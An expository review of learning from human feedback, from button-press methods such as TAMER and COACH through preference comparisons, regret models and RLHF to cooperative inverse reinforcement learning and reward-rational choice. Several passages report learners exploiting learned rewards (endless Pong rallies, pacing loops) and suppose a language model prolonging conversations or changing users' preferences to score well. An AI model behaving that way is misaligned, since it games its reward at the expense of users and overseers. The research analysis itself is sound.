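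The only signals were −1 and +1, so a trainer could not report an advantage of 0.1 directly, but she could press +1 after one correct action in ten, which averages 0.1 per correct action. Arumugam and colleagues found that feedback fell as the learner improved, and took this as a sign that it depended on the policy. But feedback to Deep TAMER fell too. In the task of walking to the block, most of the feedback was negative and responded to early mistakes. Such feedback falls as mistakes become rarer, even if the trainer's standards never change.

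### Reward, label or advantage

COACH treats feedback partly as reward and partly as communication. Like a reward maximiser, it puts the trainer's number straight into an update without inferring what she wants. But the update is justified by a theory of what she means, in which the number describes the action, the learner and her opinion of the learner together. A +1 for the same step gives a lot of information about a beginner and almost none about an expert. COACH relies on the trainer to adjust her feedback as the learner improves. If she doesn't, and the eligibility trace is long, COACH becomes a reward maximiser in practice.

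Later surveys made COACH the third entry in a standard list. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) sorts methods by whether they treat feedback as a policy label (Advise), a reward (TAMER) or an advantage (COACH). *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) gives the same list, except that it treats TAMER's predictions as values under the best policy. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) counts COACH as policy shaping, the category that usually contains Advise. The classifications differ because some surveys group methods by what the feedback means and others by which part of the learner it changes.

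Zhang and colleagues conclude from their list that the right interpretation of feedback may vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions, so they suggest learners that work with every kind of feedback or infer which kind they are getting. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review is more definite, presenting TAMER, Advise and COACH as steps towards recognising that "human feedback is not an MDP reward" (a reward in the reinforcement learning sense). It calls this recognition the family's central theoretical contribution and says MacGlashan and colleagues "showed" that feedback is policy-dependent and that trainers assess improvement.

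The evidence supports part of this. The crowd-worker study clearly contradicts the assumption that people's feedback depends only on the state and the action, and the loops that trainers create show that maximising their feedback over a long future can fail badly. But the claim about improvement rests largely on one step of a scripted walk, where the steady and degrading groups did not follow the predicted order. People also kept praising the virtual dog after a week of perfect walks, when the advantage of its steps should have been close to zero. Advise and COACH both reject treating feedback as reward, but they contradict each other, because if feedback labels an action as "right", as Advise assumes, it should not depend on the learner's past.

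Maximising human feedback can still work. MacGlashan and colleagues themselves cite Cobot and the training of a prosthetic arm as partial successes for that approach, and Knox and Stone's far-sighted frogs learned well once the maze task was continuing. Researchers also had a practical reason for moving away from scores for single actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a learner has to wait for a person if it needs a score for each action, and recommends feedback that people can give indirectly and in their own time.

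## Comparisons between behaviours and the return of a learned reward

A trainer with a button has to watch for as long as the learner practises. That works for a robot that learns to follow a ball in two minutes, but a deep neural network may need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed people pairs of short clips of the learner's behaviour, asked which was better, and used the answers to build a reward function. The learner could then practise on its own, while people judged less than 1% of what it did.

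### A reward inferred from answers

Each clip lasted one or two seconds. People could pick either clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair. To learn from the answers, the program assumed that every step has a hidden reward and that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. If $\hat{r}$ is the current estimate of that reward, the probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

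$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the results of paired comparisons into scores. Elo ratings in chess follow the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose the current estimate in the corridor is +1 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left. One clip shows two steps right, for a total of 2. The other shows a step left and then a step right, for a total of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives the first clip a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the figure to 79%. The program then changes $\hat{r}$ to make people's answers more probable. An answer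 in favour of the second clip changes $\hat{r}$ more than one in favour of the first, because the formula gave it a lower probability.

As the learner practised, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to maximise the estimated reward, the program drew new clips from its latest behaviour, and each batch of answers improved the estimate. The program kept three versions of the reward model and mostly chose pairs on which their predictions differed, although choosing pairs at random worked better in some tasks.

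TAMER also fitted a model to human feedback, but its model predicted the feedback itself. When people compare behaviours, they never give a number. The program treats each answer as evidence about a reward it assumes the person has in mind, so the fitting step follows the communication view. The next step follows the reward-signal view, because the learner maximises the fitted reward over many steps, as it would a game's score. The designers still have to assume something about what people mean, but that assumption is now part of the formula that links rewards to answers.

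### What a few hours of answers could teach

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then took three to five seconds per comparison, or 30 minutes to five hours per task in total. In the robot tasks, learners trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those that received the true reward. The games needed 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

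People's answers trained a simulated four-legged robot better than those of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. In the racing game Enduro, a learner trained on people's answers beat one trained on the game's score. A learner that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but people favoured any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

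The researchers also taught behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

Sophie's and TAMER's trainers gave more praise than blame, and the surplus could create positive reward cycles. Comparisons avoid this surplus because a person who has to choose between two clips cannot favour both. Christiano and colleagues instead chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. In the robot tasks, comparisons also trained better learners than scores did, even when a program supplied perfect scores. In the Atari games, neither was reliably better.

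The learned reward could still mislead the learner. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a learner playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The early clips contained too little good play for the reward model to capture the whole reward, and the learner maximised the part the model had captured. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduced the problem, because people could judge the odd behaviour once it appeared.

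The researchers also prevented episodes from ending early. A simulated robot's episode normally stops when the robot falls over, which gives the learner a hint about the task. They replaced such endings with penalties that the learner had to discover, and ran the Atari games as one continuous episode. They wanted human answers to be the only source of guidance, but the change also made the tasks resemble the continuing maze in which Knox and Stone's far-sighted frogs had succeeded.

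### From clips to replies

For language models, people compared replies to the same prompt instead of clips. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine replies from best to worst, and the program split each ranking into pairs, giving six pairs for four replies and 36 for nine. Pairs from the same ranking are closely related, and the reward model could overfit if trained on them separately, so OpenAI trained it on all the pairs from a ranking together.

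The language model then learned to write replies that scored higher on the reward model. Most people now use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) to mean this whole procedure, from collecting comparisons to maximising the fitted reward. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons have become so common that many people treat RLHF as a synonym for learning from preferences, although people can give many other kinds of signal.

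A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) still describes preference optimisation, with or without a reward model, as a dominant way to align language models. Shi's examples show that the displays have become richer. One recent interface, DxHF, splits two replies into claims and links the similar ones, so that annotators can see where the replies differ. But the annotator still chooses one reply, and the training data records only that choice.

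A machine can also make the comparisons. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) took pairs of replies from six existing datasets and had a language model judge them again, separately for each of 66 values written by people. For every pair and value, the model estimated how likely a human judge committed to that value would be to prefer each reply or to have no preference.

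### Do people add up rewards?

The Bradley–Terry formula needs a score for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues used the total reward within it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued that people don't judge clips by this total, which leaves out where a clip starts and ends. In one example, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but stops before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it contains no damage, yet most people would prefer the second.

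They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best possible decisions. If $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the state and action values under the best policy, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Each term in the regret is an advantage with its sign reversed. COACH had also treated a button press as an advantage, but relative to the learner's current policy rather than the best one. The formula for preferences stays the same, except that negative regret replaces total reward.

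Suppose a person wants the learner in the corridor to reach the goal quickly, so the true reward is −0.75 per step, without discounting. One clip shows the learner walking from cell 1 to cell 3, and another shows it walking from cell 3 back to cell 1. Both clips have two steps and a total reward of −1.5, so someone who added up rewards would have no preference. The walk towards the goal has a regret of 0. Each step back wastes two steps, itself and the step needed to undo it, so the other clip has a regret of 3. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the walk towards the goal about 95% of the time.

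To find out how people judge behaviour, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and every move cost a little. The workers learned these amounts by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

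Each model's score was its average loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the answers people chose. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the chosen answer, so regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well. A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward. People's choices still depended on how much each clip had improved or worsened the van's position, which total reward does not measure.

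The regret model also learned better rewards from small samples. With about 18 to 90 preferences, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs that model produced policies worse than random driving.

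The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. Knox and colleagues tested it with a delivery game designed so that the best route was difficult to see from most positions, but the game is still far simpler than judging a legal argument. Regret also takes a lot of computation, because the optimal values change each time the program adjusts the reward. The researchers used an approximation that suits a small grid. Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method, avoids the calculation by assuming that preferences reflect regret and learning a policy directly from them.

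### What an unlimited supply of answers could not reveal

Knox and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited answers from people who follow the regret model perfectly, there is always enough information to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Answers based on summed reward can lack this information, even under the same conditions.

One of their examples offers a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. A person who reliably prefers the higher total will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Her answers therefore do not reveal whether the prize exceeds 10, which it must for the gamble to be a good idea. Someone who judged the decisions would rank the gamble above or below the safe action regardless of its outcome, which would reveal whether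 it is a good idea. Occasional mistakes by the first person would help the learner, because people make more mistakes when two totals are close.

A more common problem arises in tasks that can end at different times. Comparisons remove a trainer's excess praise, but the program can still add a constant to the reward it learns for every step. The constant raises the total reward of two clips of equal length by the same amount, so it doesn't change the predicted preferences. But if it is large enough, the learner gets the most reward by never finishing the task.

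### An advantage in the place of a reward

Most systems assume that people judge behaviours by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens to these systems if people actually judge by regret. The program fits a number to each step so that the totals explain people's answers. If the answers depend on regret, the fitted numbers are advantages under the best policy, and the program then maximises them as if they were rewards.

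With perfect data and the right constant, this mistake is harmless. In the corridor, a step right has an advantage of 0 and a step left from cell 2 or 3 has an advantage of −1.5. Whatever the discount factor, no route can earn more than 0, and the only way to earn 0 is to keep stepping right. Using the advantages as rewards even makes learning easier, because the best action at each step has the highest immediate reward. The advantages equal the true reward plus the potential-based bonus that Ng and colleagues had recommended in 1999, with each state's true value as its potential. In simulations, Q-learning learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward. It also did unnecessary work, because a learner that knows the advantages can choose the action with the highest one.

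The mistake can do damage through the constant added to each number. Adding 1 to 0 and −1.5 gives the corridor trainer's original numbers, +1 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left, which fit people's comparisons equally well. With these numbers, a myopic learner still walks to the goal, but a far-sighted one paces between cells 2 and 3 forever. If the constant is too low, every loop has a negative total reward, and a robot that should patrol indefinitely will look for a way to end the episode.

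Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated answers based on regret. Maximising the fitted numbers as rewards gave different results from choosing the highest number in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which method would do better from the value of the best loop and whether the task was supposed to end. The mistake often goes unnoticed because the two methods rarely give different results.

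Knox and colleagues also found that they could partly fix this by letting clips continue after the goal, with the learner standing still for a reward of 0. In the corridor, someone who judges by regret is indifferent between two good steps and one good step that reaches the goal followed by a pause. The two totals are equal only if a good step is worth 0, which fixes the constant. In the simulations, adding such clips brought the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. They warned that learners could still have an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

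### Why a whole reply hides the difference

None of this causes problems in the usual training of language models, because developers treat a whole reply as one action. The model produces its reply a word or part of a word at a time, but the reward comes only at the end, and training does not add it to the rewards for later replies. This amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$ between turns of a conversation. The model learns to give the reply with the highest score, so it behaves the same whether that score is a reward or an advantage.

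Knox and colleagues found it odd that the score is usually interpreted as a reward. If it is a reward, developers have chosen to ignore the rest of the conversation without saying why, and they cannot learn from comparisons of single replies what discount factor they should have used. Ignoring the rest of the conversation needs no explanation if the score is an advantage, because the annotator has already taken later turns into account. Knox and Stone had defended TAMER's myopia in the same way.

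The interpretation of the scores would matter if developers added them up over a conversation. Suppose the reward model gives every decent reply about +1. Solving a problem in ten turns would then earn more than solving it in two, so the language model would have an incentive to prolong conversations. Developers could not detect this from the scores, because annotators compare replies to the same prompt and do not judge how long a conversation should be.

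### Teaching people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later tried to close the gap by changing how people answered rather than changing the learning algorithms, again using the delivery game. This goes against Knox and Stone's earlier advice to suit the algorithm to the feedback people naturally give. The table shows whether people's answers moved towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

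| Change | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's total or regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The first comparison had about 40 people per group and the others had nine or ten, so small samples may partly explain the failures. People who had to calculate regret and then learn a new game also reported more trouble concentrating. In that experiment, even the untrained group's answers fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted summed reward. This supports the 2022 finding and means that teaching had less room to improve the fit.

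The question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Most of the changes improved the learned rewards, but teaching people to add up rewards made the learned rewards worse. The researchers attributed this to the limits of what answers based on summed reward can reveal, so answers that match an algorithm's assumption more closely are not always more useful to it.

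Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. This let the researchers distinguish regret from a third model, in which people judge how much a clip improved the van's prospects, luck included. A question meant to encourage this third kind of judgement instead moved people significantly towards regret. The wording of a question affects the answers, but designers cannot yet predict how. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people to judge both outcomes and decisions, because each judgement contains information the other lacks. For example, winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, even if buying the ticket was a mistake.

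Their experiments concern routes through a game. They note that most language model training uses single replies, for which the rival models of human preference predict the same choices. To their knowledge, developers have not widely adopted comparisons of longer interactions.

### The case for a crude model of people

The main argument for learned rewards is that they require much less human feedback. Christiano and colleagues estimated that using a separate reward model cut the human interaction needed by a factor of about 1,000. For an Atari game, five hours of human comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and computing cost about $25. At those prices, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

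A reward model also removes several problems that earlier designers had blamed on trainers. Cobot's users lost interest, and the virtual dog's trainers praised good steps less once the dog had mastered them. A fitted model gives the same behaviour the same score however often it occurs, and people can spend their limited time on the cases that are hardest for it to score. It can also score behaviour that nobody has seen, but this is its main risk, as the endless rallies in Pong showed.

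The method also does not need an accurate theory of how people choose. Knox and colleagues, its most persistent critics on this point, found that assuming that people judge by summed reward works reasonably well even when they judge by regret, and that a larger sample made up for much of the difference in the delivery game. In 2023 they called the method "remarkably effective" for language models. They object that designers who misread the numbers will not know when it is about to fail.

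### What a choice leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a different criticism, which would apply even if researchers had a perfect model of how people choose. They object to treating preferences as the thing to satisfy. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and a choice between two replies does not show those reasons. An annotator may prefer a reply because it is honest or because it is polite. Either reason would explain the choice, but the two favour different replies when honesty requires some bluntness.

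Using a single reward also means assuming that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom. That person may find neither option better without regarding them as equal. Both Christiano's program and Knox's experiments discarded answers that expressed neither a preference nor equality, so the reward models had no data showing that those choices were hard.

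Training usually gives every annotator's answers equal weight. If most annotators miss a form of discrimination, the model will learn to ignore it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, partly because they tend to know more about it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also criticises training for treating a deep moral commitment the same way as a passing taste.

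Preferences also change, and a fixed dataset records them at only one point in time, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, but this helps only until training stops. People also form preferences partly through using AI systems, a problem that *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises and that newer comparisons would not solve. A system could score well by changing what its users want, and their answers would not distinguish this from serving them well.

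Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can weigh price against quality fairly easily. They also argue that RLHF already does something better than its usual description suggests. Annotators usually answer questions such as how well a reply follows instructions, rather than reporting what they would enjoy as users, so their choices are evidence about a standard for good assistants. On this account, preferences are useful data, but it is a mistake to treat them as the goal.

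This concession brings the two sides close together, because the alternative still relies on human judgements. Bridgers, writing on the Alignment Forum, argues that people are by definition the source of information about human values, so confirming that a system is aligned will always require some human input, which should probably go beyond preference judgements. In practice, the two sides then disagree about which questions to ask people and how to combine the answers. A developer who accepts Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account could keep the Bradley–Terry formula and ask about honesty and politeness separately.

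Some evidence suggests that annotators see themselves as teachers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people answered differently when they believed a machine would learn from their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Treating such answers as reports of what people like misinterprets them, even if the reward model predicts every one correctly.

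## Models that treat every human signal as a choice to be interpreted

An annotator who answers to teach a norm picks her answer for its effect on the learner, so the learner will misread her unless it takes her teaching into account. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made teaching part of the learning problem. It identified two faults in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the reward function that would make those actions sensible. First, a robot that watched a person make coffee and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her, but making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

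### A goal that only one player knows

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, which depends on a quantity, $\theta$, that only the person knows. The robot uses her actions as evidence about $\theta$ and tries to achieve her actual goal rather than maximise her feedback.

In one example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$ and the person considered only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but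 the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If only her own output counted, that choice would be best only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach, even if the algorithm assumes they don't. They also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, and the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after those that earned the most reward. It learned best when its algorithm assumed the person was somewhat imperfect. An algorithm that assumes the person acts randomly learns nothing from a demonstration. If it assumes the person acts perfectly, many different goals predict the same route, so the person cannot show which goal is hers.

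Calculating the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation and assumes that someone can program both players, which is impossible when one of them is a person. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger problems its method could solve, the person still taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

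### A programmed reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a reward function written in code as a message. Such a function seems to be the clearest case for the reward-signal view, because the programmer has stated exactly what to maximise. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward function literally may later drive through lava.

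Inverse reward design assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. If $r^*$ is the reward she really intends, the probability that she writes $\tilde r$ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde r\,]\big)$$

where $\xi$ is the robot's behaviour in the test environment when it follows $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ sets how good a designer the robot takes her to be. The test environment has no lava, so an intended reward that penalises lava explains Alice's choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava. If it plans cautiously, judging each step by the worst of the plausible rewards, it goes around.

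In simulations, this worked reliably when the robot could identify each kind of terrain. It also helped when the robot had only raw measurements of each square and no lava detector. It worked less well when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The inference was harder then, because the robot had to find rewards based on the raw measurements that explained behaviour planned from the labels. The same caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. No outside designers took part, so the experiments don't show whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes assumed in the model.

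The same reasoning could stop the learner in the corridor from pacing. Suppose it knows that the trainer chose +1 and −0.5 while watching a myopic learner, which walked straight to the goal. Her numbers are then evidence that she wants the learner to walk to the goal. If she had wanted it to pace, she could have picked numbers that made the myopic learner pace.

### Options and what they stand for

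Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for all such signals. The learner treats whatever the person does as a choice, $c$, from a set of options, $C$. Each option stands for some behaviour, $\psi(c)$, and the person is more likely to choose an option if that behaviour has a higher reward:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

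At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the best option more and more reliably. The learner applies Bayes' rule to find which reward functions best explain her choices. To use the formula for a new kind of signal, a designer has to name the options and say what each one stands for:

| Signal | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
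| Demonstration | Every route the person could have shown | The route itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's planned route, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | For +1, what the robot did; for −1, what she expected it to do |
| Off switch | Switching the robot off or leaving it on | Staying where it is, or carrying on as planned |
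| Instruction | Every instruction she might have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

When the options are two clips, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A demonstration usually reveals more than a comparison because the person has chosen one route over all the others, rather than over a single alternative.

The options a person rejected can also change what her signal means. A robot told "Do not go into the water" can obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. SABL, an early model of the trainer, interpreted silence similarly. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of signal is itself a choice. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it implies that a correction would not have been enough.

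Because every signal is evidence about the same reward function, a learner can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

Praise fits the scheme less well, and silence is not among the options. Jeon and colleagues let −1 stand for the behaviour the trainer expected because studies had found that people judge a robot against their expectations, which is also the idea behind COACH. If the trainer in the corridor expects a step right and the robot takes one, praise and punishment stand for the same behaviour, so the formula gives each a probability of 50%. The virtual dog's trainers, however, kept praising it after a week of perfect walks.

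Other designers can give the same signal a different meaning. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the scheme to six kinds of feedback and takes a rating to stand for the rated behaviour, whether the rating is high or low. The designer has to assume a meaning before the formula can turn it into a probability. Jeon and colleagues warned that a robot with the wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

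### Showing and doing

The formula assumes that a person demonstrating a task picks a route for its reward, but the office-supplies example suggests that she will sometimes pick one for what it teaches. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested both possibilities in *Showing versus Doing*. In each of two experiments, 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk moved around a grid. Some simply did the task for a bonus. The others knew that another person would learn from watching them, and their bonus depended partly or wholly on how well that person did.

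The first grid had three possible goals. For two of them, one route made the destination clear early, while another could have led to a different goal for most of the way. People showing the task took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 trials out of three, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it. They were also more likely to swerve on the way to the third goal, which the researchers' model of teaching had not predicted.

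In the other experiment, white tiles were always harmless, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be harmless or lose the player two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. People who were showing the task made 1.38 return visits to places on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing it. After they first reached a coloured tile, 87% of their visits were to coloured tiles, compared with 82% for the other group. They walked back and forth over the harmless colours to show that these were safe, yet earned about as many points as the other group.

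An existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, not designed to account for teaching, inferred the true rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from the efficient ones. People therefore do teach when they have a reason to, and even a learner that isn't designed for teaching can benefit. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) argues that a learner designed for it might benefit more, since people have an incentive to act informatively when this makes the robot more helpful.

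### What if the learner is wrong about the trainer?

A literal trainer gives any signal that fits her goal, while a pedagogic trainer picks the signal that best helps the learner infer that goal. Suppose a trainer wants her dog either to stay on the path or to reach the house, and the two goals are equally likely. She can praise a step along the path or the last step into the house. Praise for the path step fits both goals, because the path leads to the house, but praise for the last step fits only the second goal.

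The dog hears praise for a path step. A literal trainer would always give this signal if her goal were the path, and half the time if it were the house. The probability that her goal is the path is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 67\%$$

A pedagogic trainer whose goal is the house knows that praise for the path step would leave a literal learner only one third confident of the house, while praise for the last step would make it certain. Under the exponential rule, she praises the path step with probability

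$$\frac{e^{1/3}}{e^{1/3} + e^{1}} \approx 0.34$$

A learner that assumes a pedagogic trainer gives "stay on the path" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.34), or about 75%. If the trainer is literal, the right figure is 67%, and the learner has inferred too much from the lack of praise for the last step. A learner that assumes a literal trainer when she is pedagogic makes the opposite error, assigning 67% when it could assign 75%.

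The overconfidence can make a learner act too soon. A learner that acts once it is 70% sure would act on this one signal if it assumed a pedagogic trainer, but would wait for more evidence if it assumed a literal one. If the trainer is actually literal, the learner that acts would be wrong a third of the time, while expecting to be wrong only a quarter of the time.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that a human is literal or pedagogic. They called the robot itself literal or pedagogic to match its assumption, and ranked the four possible human-robot pairs by their shared payoff. From best to worst, the pairs are two pedagogic partners, a pedagogic human with a literal robot, two literal partners, and a literal human with a pedagogic robot. They proved that this order never reverses, although neighbouring pairs can tie.

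Each step in the ranking has a short proof. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, because she adapts her signals to it. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic one cannot help. A pedagogic human with a literal robot therefore always does at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot.

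The theorem ranks the two mismatched pairs by payoff, not by how much each loses through the mismatch. A designer confident that people will teach exactly as the model predicts should still build the pedagogic robot. The dog example also shows how much the ranking can depend on the human. If they must guess after one signal, both kinds of learner guess the same goal, and they are right 75% of the time with a literal trainer and 83% with a pedagogic one.

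Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*. As the theorem predicts, the literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately from people who were trying to teach than the pedagogic robot did from people who were just doing the task. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the humans followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot had clearly done better.

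Part of the reason is that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. Milli and Dragan simulated people who mixed the two styles. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time when everyone used the same even mixture, but 90% of the time when each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted a real participant. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

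Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can predict people's signals better and still be worse for inferring their goals. Their example has two goals and three signals. Signals 1 and 3 each occur with only one of the goals, so only signal 2 is ambiguous. In nine observations, signal 2 comes once from a person with goal A and twice from people with goal B. One model makes signal 2 equally likely under both goals. Another makes it twice as likely under B, which is right for inference, but greatly underestimates how often people with goal B give signal 3. The first model gives the nine signals four times the probability that the second does. Yet the second infers the goals better, because signal 3 reveals the goal even when the model underestimates its frequency.

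### How far people depart from the exponential rule

Literal and pedagogic models both usually assume the exponential rule, whose main advantage is that it predicts that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) suggests that this is why the rule has succeeded and is still widely used, but acknowledges that the rule misses much about how people decide.

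The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects how much a learner infers from each answer. Suppose a learner is deciding which of two clips is better and knows that their rewards differ by 1.5. At $\beta = 1$, one answer multiplies the odds by about 4.5. At $\beta = 5$, it multiplies them by about 1,800, so a learner that assumes 5 when the true value is 1 becomes almost certain after a single answer, even though such answers are wrong 18% of the time. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, in simulations and a user study, that overestimating people's rationality can make a learner's inferences much worse. Fitting $\beta$ to real data for each kind of feedback helped, even when people's errors were systematic. When people performed a task very badly, the learner learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations.

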